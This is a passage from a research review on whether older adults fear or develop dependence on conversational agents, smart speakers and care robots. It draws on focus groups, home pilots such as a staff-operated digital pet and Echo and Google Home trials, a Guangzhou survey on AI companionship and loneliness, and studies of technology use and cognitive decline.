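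Pepper cannot yet do such household jobs, as participants realised, and a chatbot cannot carry anything. An agent connected to the lights and the front door could still save someone a few short walks a day. The interviews show that older people expect this, but not how much less anyone would walk.

Some of the Swiss professionals worried that caregivers, themselves included, might come to trust the readings from a wearable device more than what the patient told them. One said that it might be harder to take patients' needs seriously when clear facts contradicted them. The older person is then harmed by the caregiver's dependence on the machine. A conversational agent that sends a nurse a daily report on its user could have the same effect, even if the user hardly relies on it.

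### Losing company

Almost all the Swiss participants thought that robots lacked a human quality that care requires, and many feared that robots would replace human care. They mostly imagined other people choosing robots over human care. One professional said they would rather tell the family to visit more often than receive a Pepper robot as a gift. A family caregiver imagined a nurse sending the robot with the tea so that she could spend more time on her phone.

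The fear that older people would shut themselves away with a robot is different, because the user would be to blame. Wangmo and colleagues report in their 2025 article that it was caregivers who stressed this risk in the German-speaking interviews. Who raised it matters when citing such interviews as evidence of what older people fear. Older people and professional caregivers also saw the robot Pepper as a way to reduce loneliness. The older participants had good reason to worry about losing contact with the people who came to see them. One man in the project valued his brief contact with the people who brought his food, because they got to know each other over time.

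Some of the Australians feared that this contact would stop, without anyone intending it, once a device checked on people instead. Neighbours and relatives in their area looked after one another by phoning regularly, sharing house keys, and opening and closing their curtains to signal that they were well. Participants accepted that sensors might be more reliable in an emergency, but one woman imagined a family that would "just put Nana in a house with a robot" and visit her next year.

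Another Australian made a point that rarely comes up in research on displacement. She thought that constantly asking a robot for things would make people selfish. When she wants to tell a friend about last night's party but finds that the friend has trouble at home, she has to set the party aside and listen, which a robot never requires her to do. She feared that people would get out of practice at being with others, which could happen even to someone who sees as many people as before. This fear probably applies better to a language-model companion, which will talk about the party for as long as the user likes, than to any device she had seen in 2019.

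Hardly anyone in these studies feared emotional dependence, meaning being unable to give up a machine's company. One Swiss family caregiver came close, comparing Pepper with television and wondering about becoming addicted to it. More often, people found the idea of a machine as company unconvincing, so they had little reason to fear becoming attached to one. An Australian woman compared it to the automated phone line of Telstra, a telephone company, where "you know they are not listening to you".

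By contrast, a woman in Wolfe's study said that she sometimes thought of Alexa as her best friend. The researchers present her remark as an example of the benefits of adopting technology. Only two of the study's 28 participants had used ChatGPT, so the interviews probably understate how much people would worry about emotional dependence if they knew how well current agents hold a conversation. People who are already attached to an agent also may not mention that attachment as a worry.

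### Losing control

A few people in the Swiss interviews feared that the robot Pepper might malfunction and hurt them. One older person imagined it tearing off an arm instead of saying hello, and a family caregiver imagined it deciding to strangle someone. Of the fears raised in the interviews, this one matters least for chatbots because they have no body.

Some Australians feared a "bossy" robot that would tell them when to take their medication. Santini's participants disliked a proactive coach for a similar reason. Other Australians worried that the government would control them through such devices. Still, participants agreed that some outside control would be acceptable if they could switch a robot off or override a driverless car, and if only relatives or trusted caregivers monitored them, with their consent.

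Much of the disagreement about control arose because people meant different things by independence. One Australian woman thought a machine that did everything for her would end her independence, which to her meant doing things herself. A man in another group had watched his father lose his will to live when he lost his driving licence. He thought his father would probably have used a driverless car to get his independence back. To him, independence meant being able to go where you like, even if you aren't the one driving.

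A conversational agent could increase independence in one sense while reducing it in the other. If a man with poor eyesight has a chatbot read his letters and draft the replies, he no longer needs his niece to come and do it, but he also does less of his own correspondence. If he were asked on a questionnaire whether the agent had made him more independent, his answer would depend on which sense he had in mind.

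An and colleagues list two more studies in which older people feared dependence, but do not explain what those people meant by it. In one, Möller and colleagues (2022) interviewed older people in Europe and Japan. German and Japanese participants did not want an agent to look too realistic, because it might fool them, and they worried about the cost of electricity and the internet connection. The study may have been part of e-VITA, a European and Japanese project that held workshops and focus groups in four countries. *Interaction with a Virtual Coach for Active and Healthy Ageing* (McTear, Jokinen and colleagues, 2023) describes the coach that this project was building. The coach would use data from home sensors and the emotion in the user's voice to make personal recommendations, making it far more proactive than a smart speaker.

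The other is a 2024 study by Jin and colleagues of an AI system for reminiscing with music. Knowing what its participants feared would be especially useful, because this system was generative and most of the others were not. An and colleagues report that participants became more willing to share their data once the researchers had explained what the system did, so some fears about privacy evidently depend on not knowing how a device works. Fear of dependence may be harder to ease this way, because a clear account of everything an agent can do might well make it worse.

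### Seeming old

Many people in these studies, across a wide range of ages, thought that agents were a good idea for somebody else. An Austrian retiree of 66 said she might be happy to have the coach in 30 years. An Italian woman of 62 thought she might see things differently in ten years. The older people in the Swiss interviews were about 87 on average, yet one of them would have given a free Pepper to someone with dementia. Other participants thought that people of that age were too old to start.

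One reason is stigma. "Needing a system like this means being old and not self-sufficient," said a 64-year-old Italian woman in Santini's study, who added that thinking she needed it made her feel even older. An and colleagues found that people in several studies avoided agents so that others would not see them as needing help. In one study they describe, some people with dementia thought an agent could give them more confidence in daily life but felt that its presence constantly reminded them of getting old.

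Stigma and fear of decline both lead people to refuse conversational agents, and people often express them in the same words. When a man says that an agent would take over his decisions, he may be predicting that his mind would decline if he used one. He may also be telling the interviewer that his mind is still good and that he isn't the kind of person these products are made for.

A man who believes that reminders destroy memory can, without contradicting himself, recommend agents to frailer people whose memory is already poor. Someone who can no longer remember her tablets has little ability left to lose and a lot to gain from a reminder, while he still has an ability worth protecting. His advice therefore doesn't show whether this belief is his real motive.

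The label "memory aids" may have put off some participants in Wolfe's study. When surveyed about which features they might want in a caregiving chatbot, 25 of the 28 chose appointment reminders and 21 chose daily medication reminders, but only 11 chose memory aids, even though a reminder is a memory aid. Busy people of any age have appointments, whereas "memory aid" suggests that something is wrong with the user's memory. Some participants may have had a different kind of device in mind, though, and 28 people are too few to support a firm conclusion.

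An experiment could separate the two motives better. Researchers could show two groups of older people the same reminder service, describing it to one group as a product for busy professionals and to the other as a product for seniors, and ask both whether it would weaken their memory. If fewer people in the first group expected harm, part of what sounds like fear of decline would be dislike of the "seniors" label.

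A device's visibility also matters. In the German-speaking Swiss interviews, only a few people mentioned stigma, and only about wearable devices. One older person remembered a smartwatch so clunky that anyone could see its wearer was old and needed it, but thought the design had since improved. Wangmo and colleagues suggest in the 2025 article that smartwatches will carry less stigma as more people wear them for other purposes. ChatGPT should also carry less stigma, since people of all ages use it and nobody else can see it on a phone. If stigma were the main objection, older people would become less reluctant as chatbots spread. But Gwen's objection would remain as strong, because other people's use of chatbots would give her memory no more exercise.

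### What these conversations can and cannot show

Interviews and focus groups are good at finding reasons that researchers hadn't thought of. A questionnaire about dependence would probably not have asked whether robots make people worse at listening to a friend, or whether nurses would stop believing their patients. Long conversations also show the conditions under which people are afraid. Santini's participants feared for their decisions if the coach was too proactive, which is something designers can address.

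To check that they had found most of the reasons, Wolfe and colleagues first analysed half of their interviews until no new themes appeared, then analysed the other half, which produced none either. This suggests that another dozen interviews with similar people would have added little. But they recruited through a university's pool of research volunteers, who they note may be more comfortable with technology than most people, so the check cannot show what people outside that pool would have said.

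None of these studies can show how common a fear is. Wangmo and colleagues did not set out to count how often each issue came up, and in a focus group such a count would mean little anyway. If one person at a table of eight says that machines will make everyone stop thinking and five others nod, the five may have arrived with the same fear, found it plausible just then, or been polite. At the Australian events, a researcher stayed at each table and summarised the earlier discussions for every new group. This made for richer conversation, but it means that a fear heard at four tables may have started with one person.

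The questions also shaped the answers. The Swiss interviewers asked about financial, social and ethical concerns with each device. The Australian facilitators asked what people would not like about a technology, and also whether it would be worth having if it let them stay at home longer. These questions encouraged people to name drawbacks, including people who might never have thought about dependence on their own. Wangmo and colleagues acknowledge that participants may also have given answers they thought would sound respectable, and wanting to keep doing things for oneself is a very respectable answer.

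People cannot report harm from a machine they have not used, and they may be poor judges of how they would feel about using it. One Swiss participant at first refused every aid, but now has a stairlift and an adjustable bed and wishes they had accepted them much earlier. This is a reason to doubt people who are sure they would hate being helped. It does not show that the help was harmless, because someone can be glad of a stairlift while using it weakens their legs.

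## Home pilots: what people said after living with an avatar or smart speaker

In a home pilot, researchers install a device, usually leave it for two or three months, and then interview the people who used it. These people can describe how the agent affected their daily lives, which most focus-group participants could only imagine. The studies are small and have no comparison group, so they are better at showing what reliance looks like than how often it develops.

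### A digital pet with people behind it

In *Pilot testing a digital pet avatar for older adults*, Chi, Sparks and colleagues (2017) reanalysed an existing study's interviews with ten older adults who had spent three months with a cartoon dog or cat on a tablet. The team named dependence as a major concern, and their paper is one of the five in An and colleagues' count.

Two other papers by the same group describe such a pilot in more detail. *Evaluation of a Digital Companion for Older Adults with Mild Cognitive Impairment* (Demiris, Thompson and colleagues, 2016) reports the questionnaire results. *Negotiating Relation Work with Telehealth Home Care Companionship Technologies* (Lazar, Thompson and colleagues, 2018) describes how participants dealt with the staff who operated the pet. Both cover ten women aged 68 to 89 who lived in or around Seattle. All three papers almost certainly describe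 the same women, so they count as one piece of evidence.

Call-centre workers in Asia operated the pet, though it looked automatic. When a woman tapped the screen, a worker could hear her and, unless she had blocked the camera, see her. The worker typed a reply, which the tablet read aloud in a synthetic American voice while the animal's mouth moved. Some replies were scripted and others were improvised. Staff were on duty day and night and also started conversations themselves, to chat or to ask whether a woman had taken her medication. They kept notes on each woman, so whoever was working could ask how she had liked the film she had mentioned.

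Participants liked having a friend who was always available when they were lonely, and valued the reminders about medication and diet. Some were reassured that someone would ask if they were all right after hearing a strange noise. When one woman talked about two funny crows at her birdbath, the worker found her a picture of crows in a birdbath. Others complained that the pet repeated itself, forgot what they had said or interrupted their naps, and one wished she could hug it.

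At the end of the pilot, most of the women did not want to keep using the pet. Many were relieved to see it go because it had taken so much effort. They also said they would miss it, though this does not amount to emotional dependence. They had got used to it, enjoyed having something to talk to and formed relationships with the staff. Only one kept it, after the company offered her a price she could afford; the usual charge was about $200 a month.

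In the questionnaires, four of the eight women who completed the pilot described themselves as attached or very attached to the pet. Their average anxiety score rose from 3.75 to 5 on a scale that runs to 21, while the other four women's average fell from 1.75 to 0.75. Demiris and colleagues suggest that the attached women may have become more anxious because they had to give the pet up. But those women were more anxious to begin with, so anxiety may have led to attachment. Their scores also rose by only five points in total, which could be explained by one woman having a bad two weeks.

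### Whose company the women were keeping

The researchers told the women from the start that people operated the pet, and many of the women became more interested in those people than in the pet. One woman stopped thinking of it as a pet once she saw that it was just a means for someone to talk to her. Another lost patience when a worker, playing the cat, talked about dreaming of chasing rabbits. She said she had friends and things to do, and was "not a little child".

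The software gave every worker the same face and voice, but the women learned to tell the workers apart. One woman recognised a worker by their sense of humour. The woman who disliked the rabbits asked questions she knew some workers wouldn't answer, to reach the one she wanted. At the end she hoped to say goodbye to each of them. Another woman felt that a couple of the workers really knew and cared about her.

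So a woman who said she would miss the pet may have meant that she would miss people, which makes the pilot weak evidence about attachment to software. Lazar and colleagues gathered from press reports that the company meant to replace the staff with AI once that was feasible, and it had already increased the number of scripted answers. A customer could then lose the staff who had known her, even though the cat and its voice stayed the same.

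The pilot is also a poor test of displacement, because most of the women already had people to turn to. Of the eight with usable scores, six reported having support about "most of the time" and two about "some of the time". The women wanted more from the humans behind the pet, and were frustrated that these workers asked personal questions but were not allowed to answer any. One woman decided to keep her deeper experiences to herself for that reason. An Australian in the focus groups had feared that talking to machines would put people out of practice at listening to a friend, but these women wanted to listen and the company's rules prevented it.

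The human operators also made the pet harder to ignore. One woman came home after a long day and the pet started a conversation, "but I was gracious," she said. Others worried about waking the operators or getting them into trouble. A woman who left the study early had called the device a threat because it brought strangers into her "precious, private apartment". A proactive agent without human operators would still interrupt people, but they would have less reason to feel rude about turning it off.

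A language-model agent can now do much of what the call centre did, including improvising a reply and remembering a film. People may become less attached to it because nobody is there to know or care about them, or more attached because it answers without the delay of typing and can talk for hours without getting tired. The pilot cannot show which effect is stronger.

### Memory and mood over the three months

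Demiris and colleagues wanted to study people with mild cognitive impairment, and screened volunteers by telephone for signs of it. Before and after the three months, they gave the women a ten-minute test of thinking and questionnaires on social support, depression and anxiety. Lazar and colleagues report that two women scored above 26 on the thinking test, which indicates no impairment, seven scored between 21 and 25, and one preferred not to take it.

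The eight people who stayed in the pilot gained an average of 0.13 points out of 30 on this test, or one point between them. The overall average rose from 21.9 to 23.5 mainly because the first figure includes two women who dropped out, one of whom had more advanced impairment. The rise therefore offers little reassurance to anyone afraid that an agent will dull the mind. There was no comparison group, so nobody can tell whether the eight would have scored differently without the pet. A general test like this would probably also miss the loss of a specific habit, such as keeping track of pills.

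The other changes were small too. The average depression score fell from 3.5 to 2.5 out of 27. Social support rose most on questions about having someone to do enjoyable things with, by about 6 points out of 100 among the women who stayed. A woman who counted the call-centre staff as company could score higher on these questions without seeing her friends any more often.

### Speakers that turned into toys

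Smart speakers work without staff, and many owners lose interest in them. Trajkova and Martin-Hammond, in *Alexa is a Toy* (2020), held eight focus groups with 38 residents of a retirement community with sites in Maryland, Virginia and Washington, D.C. Thirty-six of them had owned an Amazon Echo for at least a year, through a programme for volunteers who wanted to try one. By then, only seven used it every day, 24 used it a little, and five had abandoned it. The other two residents had not yet adopted one.

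Some of the 24 participants called themselves non-users of the Echo, even though they described asking it for the weather each morning or playing piano music they liked. To them, "using" a device meant needing it. They called the Echo a toy and said they could easily do the same things in other ways if someone took it away, so by their account they did not depend on it.

Many stopped using the Echo for practical reasons. They could see several days of weather on a phone, while the Echo gave them one, and one resident said it worked once in every six attempts. More than half lived in two-person households, and some limited their use because of their partners. One man's wife banned the Echo from the bedroom because she worried about privacy, and one woman switched hers on only when her husband was out.

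Some residents also objected to voice assistants on principle. One liked the Echo for music but thought it could be "an unfortunate thing" for people who wanted to stay independent. Others disliked asking an assistant to do something they could do themselves, and several linked using one to laziness. Trajkova and Martin-Hammond note that these residents often used a computer or another device for the same tasks. One resident, who found voice assistants slow, had kept an iPad on their lap for about seven years. People may not notice how much they rely on a device they have had that long.

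Habit may not fully explain the distinction, though. Some residents preferred to take part in finding information, and users do more of that work when they type a search and choose among the results than when they hear one answer. A chatbot that writes a finished answer is closer to the Echo in this respect, even though it runs on a computer. Trajkova and Martin-Hammond think the objection had more to do with how residents saw themselves, as capable people who did not yet need help.

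One resident with failing eyesight could no longer see the clock or read the community's newsletter, so every day he asked the Echo for the time and the day's events. He also had it remind him ten or fifteen minutes before he had to leave. He would probably manage worse without it, which makes him dependent in the strict sense, but the Echo had not caused his poor eyesight, and it restored some of the abilities he had lost. Another resident had joined the programme to learn to use the device before needing it.

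### Speakers that people did not want to lose

*Like another human being in the room* (Astell and Clayton, 2024) reports on five widowed people aged 87 to 95 who lived alone in flats or rooms in the same supported housing in Britain. Each had a Google Home speaker for eight weeks, and by the end all five wanted to keep it.

Jack, who was 92, had moved in after his wife died and felt lonely all the time. Evenings were worst, because everyone went to their rooms after dinner. With the speaker, he did his crossword, asked it questions and listened to Classic FM until bedtime. "I would be lost without it," he said, and compared losing it to losing somebody in his flat. Two others also reported feeling less lonely. Peter, who was 95 and had not been lonely, said the speaker was becoming a friend.

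These strong statements are predictions, because nobody had taken the speakers away. The interviewers had also asked how people would feel without a speaker, which invites a dramatic answer. Susan, who was 89, came closer to describing practical dependence. She owned a tablet that she did not know how to use, and thought she would struggle to find things out without the speaker. But the speaker had not taken over something she used to do well, so she had little ability to lose by relying on it.

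They described several things that people in focus groups had feared. Jack liked not having to get up to turn things on. Jean, who had trouble walking, could control the music from her patio without going back inside. Peter got answers to crossword clues from the speaker, although many people do crosswords to keep their minds sharp. None of them described this as a loss. Jean found it "nice to command" the device, and Astell and Clayton argue that control was part of the benefit, since a lonely person could choose to hear a voice without waiting for relatives to ring.

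The speaker seems unlikely to have displaced human contact for Jack, at least at first, because it filled hours when he would have been alone. He also played Scrabble with other residents in the afternoons. If he began staying in his room with the speaker instead, it would be displacing human contact, but that change might take longer than eight weeks to happen.

The house manager chose the five participants. The housing provider and a technology company had started the project hoping to reduce loneliness. Each participant received a personal demonstration and written instructions. The results show that very old people can quickly become fond of a simple speaker, but they don't show that most would.

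In *I Want to Continue the Conversation, But She's Gone*, Tang, Suzuki and colleagues (2026) also gave people a speaker for eight weeks, in this case an Amazon Echo Dot with a smart light bulb. The 13 participants, 12 of them women, lived alone in the American Midwest and had never used a voice assistant. They came to rely on the speaker a lot but found little companionship in it.

Tang and colleagues report that eleven participants came to rely on the speaker. Elsewhere, however, the paper counts eleven who either felt "totally comfortable" with it or had begun to rely on it, so the number who relied on it may be lower. One participant said she was not going to go without it now, and was thinking of buying a smart plug to turn on the upstairs television by voice. Another had replaced her paper shopping list, which she described as a change of habit.

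Relying on the speaker for reminders carried some risk. One woman, who used it for a medication alarm among other things, learned not to say "cancel" when an alarm went off, because that deleted the recurring alarm. Another participant got reminders with no indication of what they were for. Someone who no longer keeps track themselves would find it harder to notice either fault.

All 13 participants described the device mainly as a tool, and 12 said it had not changed their sense of social connection. They did enjoy hearing a greeting or a joke in a quiet house. One found it hard to see how a "gadget" could help with loneliness. For some, the speaker occasionally brought the family together, as when a grandmother, her son and her grandson had an impromptu dance party.

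Participants' average score on a loneliness questionnaire improved from 6.62 to 7.92, where 9 means least lonely. Tang and colleagues do not claim that the speaker reduced loneliness. The researchers visited each home twice and checked in every week, so their company may explain part of the improvement.

### Speakers in low-income housing

In *Using Smart Speaker Technology for Health and Well-being*, McCloud, Perez and colleagues (2022) gave 39 people living alone in subsidised housing in South Georgia smart speakers to use for three months. Most had incomes under $15,000 a year, and 17 had no internet connection at home until the study. They often had fewer other devices than wealthy volunteers, who can easily abandon a speaker because they have alternatives.

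Thirty participants used the speaker daily or several times a week, and 28 kept it afterwards. Nineteen agreed that it felt like another voice to talk to, and one called it part of the family. Far fewer thought that it had changed their social lives:

| After three months with the speaker | Agreed | Neutral | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| It made me feel less lonely | 9 | 19 | 8 |
| It made me feel closer to my family | 7 | 19 | 10 |
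| It gave me a chance to strengthen relationships in the building | 8 | 22 | 8 |

Some participants skipped questions, so the rows do not add up to 39. The answers give little support to either displacement or stimulation of human contact, though asking whether a speaker strengthened relationships would not show whether someone had stopped visiting a neighbour.

Three of the eleven people who gave up the speaker did so because they could not keep their internet connection. Since they had not chosen to stop, a visit a month later to ask whether they were missing appointments or feeling lonelier would have tested whether they had come to depend on the speaker, a question the other pilots leave open.

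For *Using Smart Speakers in Low-Income Senior Housing* (2021), Chung, Winship and colleagues interviewed ten residents who had speakers, two housing staff and two developers. The same team also ran the focus groups in which residents feared that quick answers would make them think less. The ten residents found the speaker helpful for daily tasks, safety, emotional well-being and feeling connected. But they had trouble setting up functions or finding instructions, so they used it for only a few things, which limits how much they could come to depend on it.

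The staff and developers had other uses in mind, such as managing the building and sending messages to residents. These uses raise a question of control, separate from concerns about memory or company, because a tenant who is happy to ask a speaker for the weather may be less comfortable with the landlord using it too.

### Why some people drift away and others hold on

Need explains part of the difference. Most of the retirement community's residents were busy and well educated, and they had phones and computers that did the same things. Jack had long, empty evenings. The man who could not see a clock used his Echo every day, though he lived in the same community as people who called it a toy.

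Living alone probably matters too, as everyone did in the three speaker pilots with the most enthusiastic users. A speaker can provide company for someone who lives alone, but it can annoy a spouse.

The pilots' different lengths may also explain their different results. The retirement community's residents were excited at first too, but lost interest over a year or more. The other pilots ended after two or three months, when some of their participants may have been at the same early stage, so their enthusiasm might not have lasted. But some of Tang and colleagues' participants were still discovering functions in the final weeks, so their reliance might have grown.

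Help from the researchers makes it harder to predict what would happen in ordinary homes. McCloud and colleagues offered weekly calls, help-desk hours and three workshops, and the residents taught one another. Without that support, more people might have given up on the device before becoming attached to it.

In the speaker studies, objections to dependence came largely from residents who hardly used their Echo, while Jack and Susan, who relied on theirs, spoke of it with pleasure. Perhaps the residents who objected used the device little because they worried about depending on it. Perhaps the fear fades once a device proves useful, as it did for the Swiss participant who at first refused a stairlift. People may also be reluctant to criticise a device to the researchers who brought it. The digital pet is a partial exception, because people who had lived with it for three months still raised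 dependence as a concern.

### What changes with a language-model companion

Tang's participants said they didn't treat the speaker as a companion because it needed exact wording, lost track of the conversation, and stopped listening just as one of them wanted to keep talking. Language-model agents have largely fixed these problems, so the speaker pilots probably understate how attached people could become to today's companion agents. The pilots may be a better guide to reliance on reminders and shopping lists, which the older devices already handled fairly well.

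Participants in AARP's diary study had chosen their own AI systems rather than being given a companion to try, but some had the same fears. Albert feared becoming dependent, and Charles wanted to keep control of his home. Nothing in the speaker pilots closely resembles Julie's late-night conversations with her AI companion. Even Jack, who took part in one of the pilots, spent much of his evening listening to the radio.

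A home pilot of such a companion could avoid earlier pilots' main weakness by including a planned break. After six months, researchers could switch the companion off for two weeks and record whether people missed medication, slept badly or rang their friends more. They would need to warn participants beforehand and restore the service for anyone who became distressed. They would also need to keep their own visits and calls the same throughout, so that they didn't mistake the effects of their own company for those of the companion.

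## Surveys, service records and case reports

In the home pilots, researchers gave devices to small groups of people and followed them. Surveys cover hundreds or thousands of people who chose for themselves whether to use an agent, so they come closer to ordinary use. But people who choose to use an agent differ from people who don't, and most surveys collect answers from each person only once. If a survey found that older people who use electronic reminders have worse memories than non-users, the reminders may have weakened their memories, or these people may have started using reminders because they were already forgetting things. Researchers call the second possibility reverse causation.

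### Companionship and loneliness in Guangzhou

*Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* (Chen, Yang and Chang, 2026) reports a survey that directly measured emotional dependence in older people. Between March and May 2026, the researchers questioned 427 people aged 60 to 89 in Guangzhou, southern China, recruiting them through six community health centres and the surrounding neighbourhoods. The average age was 71, half the participants were women, and only 16% lived alone.

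Participants counted as companionship users if, in the past three months, they had talked to an AI system for company, to share everyday experiences, to express feelings or to seek reassurance. People who used AI only for things like looking up information counted as non-users. By this definition, 168 people, or 39%, were companionship users. Most of them used the chatbot Doubao, and some used DeepSeek or Kimi, so the survey concerns current language-model agents. About a third of the companionship users talked to a chatbot less than once a week, and a quarter did so on at least five days a week.

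Pew Research Center found a figure of only 1% for Americans aged 65 and over. Part of the gap must come from the definitions, since telling a chatbot about one's day was enough to count in Guangzhou. Chen and colleagues also did not draw a random sample, so their 39% is not an estimate for the city. In a British survey, *Exploring Information Access in Aging Populations and Those With Dementia*, only one of the 35 people who described their use of generative AI used it to socialise.

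The Guangzhou team measured loneliness with three questions about lacking companionship, feeling left out and feeling isolated. Total scores range from 3 to 9, with higher scores meaning greater loneliness. The team also asked six questions, with total scores from 0 to 30, about how many relatives and friends people were in touch with, could confide in and could call on for help.

Companionship users had fewer human ties than non-users (14.4 against 16.6), yet they were less lonely (5.0 against 5.9). Chen and colleagues then adjusted for human ties, age, sex, education, income, household, health, recent bereavement and confidence with smartphones. At the average level of human ties, users scored about 1.2 points lower for loneliness, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.9 to 1.5. That is roughly the difference between answering "often" and "some of the time" to one of the three questions.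 The gap was widest among people with few ties:

| Human ties (0–30) | Predicted loneliness, non-users | Predicted loneliness, users | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 6.67 | 5.06 | 1.61 |
| 16 | 6.01 | 4.87 | 1.14 |
| 20 | 5.35 | 4.68 | 0.67 |

The difference shrinks by about 0.59 points for every five-point increase in the human ties score. If it kept shrinking at that rate, it would disappear at a score of about 26.

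A widow with nobody to ring may have more to gain from a chatbot than one whose daughter calls every evening. But people with many ties are already less lonely, which leaves less room for users to score lower than non-users. That probably isn't the whole explanation, because even non-users with a score of 20 averaged more than two points above the minimum loneliness score.

The 168 users also rated four statements about dependence from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree): that they relied on talking with AI to calm down when upset, felt unsettled when their usual application was unavailable, found it hard to stop or limit the conversations, and found it hard to manage their emotions without them. The average dependence score was 2.7, a little below the midpoint. Each extra point of dependence went with 0.75 more points of loneliness (95% confidence interval 0.49 to 1.01), after adjusting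 for the same circumstances and for how often people used the agent. Frequency of use had no clear relationship with loneliness.

### How both findings can hold

People who used conversational agents for companionship were less lonely than non-users, but among these users, the more dependent were lonelier than the less dependent.

The average user scored 2.7 for dependence and 5.0 for loneliness, and each extra point of dependence went with 0.75 more points of loneliness. By a rough calculation from these published figures, a user who scored 1 for dependence would score about 3.7 for loneliness, and one who scored 4 would score about 6.0, slightly above the average non-user's 5.9. So the most dependent users may be no less lonely than people who never talk to an agent for company, even though users as a group are less lonely.

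Neither finding shows what caused what. Talking to Doubao may have made people less lonely, or people who already felt fairly content may have been readier to try it, while the loneliest lacked the energy. Users had more schooling than non-users and more confidence with their phones. Chen and colleagues could adjust for those differences, but not for how lonely people had been before they started using Doubao, because nobody had asked them at the time.

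The link between loneliness and dependence has at least three plausible explanations. A man may grow lonelier because he talks to a chatbot in the evenings and lets his friendships lapse. He may rely on the chatbot because he is lonely and has found nothing else that helps. Or he may be depressed, which makes him feel isolated and also makes it hard to calm himself. Grief could have a similar effect. People bereaved in the past year scored about 0.9 points higher for loneliness, but a yes-or-no question about bereavement cannot measure how badly someone is grieving.

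The dependence score also has weaknesses. The first statement, about calming down, describes reliance on an agent, which need not be a problem. Someone who strongly agrees with it but strongly disagrees with the other three gets a score of 2, the same as someone who mildly disagrees with all four. The statement about managing emotions may partly measure emotional difficulty in general. Chen and colleagues wrote the four statements for this survey, had not validated them in older people, and warn against using the score to diagnose anyone.

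A third of users in the survey had very limited human networks, compared with 17% of non-users. The survey cannot show whether AI use reduced their contact with people, since they may have turned to AI because they already had few people to talk to. Surveying the same people again a year later would show whether new users lost contact with friends after they started using AI.

### Technology use and cognitive decline

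The largest body of survey evidence on memory and thinking is reassuring, though it mostly concerns older technology. Benge and Scullin (2026), in *Does Use of Digital Technologies Help or Harm Cognition among Older Adults?*, summarise their 2025 meta-analysis of 57 observational studies, which included 411,430 participants aged 50 and over, with an average age of 69 at the start. They tested the idea of "digital dementia", that a lifetime of technology use worsens thinking, against the idea that technology helps to preserve it.

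HealthDay's *Digital technology linked to lower rates of cognitive decline* (2025) reports two main results, both favouring technology users, with an odds ratio of 0.42 for cognitive impairment and a hazard ratio of 0.74 for decline over time. *Digital Dementia* (2025), a press release from Scullin's university, Baylor, describes the first result as a 58% lower risk, but 58% is the reduction in odds, not risk. If 20% of non-users are impaired, one is impaired for every four who are not, which gives odds of 0.25. Multiplying by 0.42 gives odds of 0.105 for users, which means that about 9.5% of them are impaired and their risk is 52% lower. The hazard ratio means that, during follow-up, users reached the point that a study counted as decline at about three-quarters of the rate of non-users.

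Benge and Scullin could partly guard against reverse causation because some of the studies followed people over time, for 6.2 years on average, and the association held after adjustment for how well people could think at the start. It also held after adjustment for education, health, wealth and social support, although no single factor was adjusted for in every study. In their summary, Benge and Scullin count 22 studies that controlled for health, 15 for socio-economic status and 12 for social support.

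Six years may be too short to rule out the possibility that early dementia makes people stop using technology. A woman in the earliest stage of dementia might find her phone confusing and stop using it long before a test detects anything. Researchers would then record her as a non-user who later declined. In Scientific American's *Tech Use Isn’t Driving Dementia in Older Adults*, Benge himself stressed that correlation is not causation.

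Other studies show how hard it is to tell whether low technology use contributes to cognitive decline or results from it. *Low Digital Engagement, Depressive Symptoms, and Probable Cognitive Impairment* surveyed older people in Shanghai. A statistical model in which impairment or depression led people to use less technology fitted the data as well as one in which low use came first. *Technology Activities and Cognitive Trajectories Among Community-Dwelling Older Adults*, an American study, tracked people as they took up or gave up various activities. Those who stopped shopping online lost episodic memory, the memory for particular events, faster than others did. Stopping might have harmed their memory, but they might also have stopped because their memory was already failing.

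Salthouse tested whether the gap between mentally active and inactive people widens with age. It did not among crossword players, but it sometimes does among technology users. The review *Associations of internet use and specific patterns with cognitive function* cites a study by Imamura and colleagues in which older people who used information technology declined cognitively about half as fast as non-users. Reverse causation could also widen the gap, because people with early dementia decline fastest and are likely to use less technology.

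A less reassuring result comes from the Chinese study *Beyond access*, in which older people who rated themselves as more proficient with their devices did worse on measures of thinking. One suggested explanation is that people hand mental tasks to their devices (cognitive offloading) and their thinking then declines from disuse, as people in the focus groups feared. But the proficiency ratings may be inaccurate, and people with poorer thinking may repeat a few easy operations until they feel expert at them.

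Very little of this research concerns conversational agents. The meta-analysis covered studies published between 2011 and 2024 that measured use of computers, the internet and smartphones. How far the findings apply to conversational agents depends on why technology users did better, and Scullin offers several reasons in the Baylor University press release.

One possible explanation is that technology is hard to use. Older people had to learn new software, cope with updates and work out why the internet had failed, and Scullin thinks their frustration was a sign of mental exercise. If he is right, a language-model agent that can interpret any request and fix problems itself would provide less of this benefit. Another possible explanation is that video calls and messages keep people in touch with their families. An agent that calls a grandson might help in the same way, but one that only talks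 to the user itself would not.

The press release also describes "digital scaffolding", in which reminders, satellite navigation and online banking let people keep managing their affairs while their thinking declines. Doctors diagnose dementia partly by the loss of everyday independence, so these tools could delay a diagnosis without preserving memory. This is compensation in Baltes's sense, and today's agents can probably provide it at least as well. Scaffolding can't explain the whole association, because about three-quarters of the studies relied on cognitive tests, and phone reminders don't help people with tasks such as recalling a list of words.

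### AI use and critical thinking

Surveys with questions specifically about AI are newer and much smaller. Gerlich (2025), in *AI Tools in Society*, surveyed 666 people in Britain and interviewed 50 of them. Heavier users of AI tools reported less critical thinking. Participants aged 46 and over used AI less than those aged 17 to 25 and scored higher on critical thinking.

These results provide little evidence about old age. Only 86 participants were over 55. Gerlich recruited through social media, and nearly half the sample held a doctorate. The questionnaire's list of occupations ranged from student to top management and entrepreneur but had no option for retired people.

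The measure of critical thinking is weaker still. Gerlich refers to the Halpern Critical Thinking Assessment, an established test in which people work through realistic problems, but the eight critical thinking questions in the published questionnaire only ask people to rate themselves, for instance on how often they compare sources or how confident they are of spotting fake news. Someone who wrongly believes they have good judgement would score well. Some of the questions are about information from AI tools, which a person who never uses them can hardly answer. The measure of cognitive offloading has a similar problem. One of its five questions asks whether technology has made finding information faster, and almost anyone would agree, regardless of how much they still memorise.

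The published figures are also inconsistent. The correlation between AI use and critical thinking is −0.49 in one table and −0.68 in the next. For AI use and offloading, the two figures are 0.89 and 0.72. Gerlich's *Correction* (2025) replaced a table that had duplicated another, and stated that the conclusions were unaffected. But the new table, on how often people do mentally demanding activities, gives the same figures for the effect of education as the original article gives for its effect on critical thinking. Two different outcomes would be very unlikely to match so closely.

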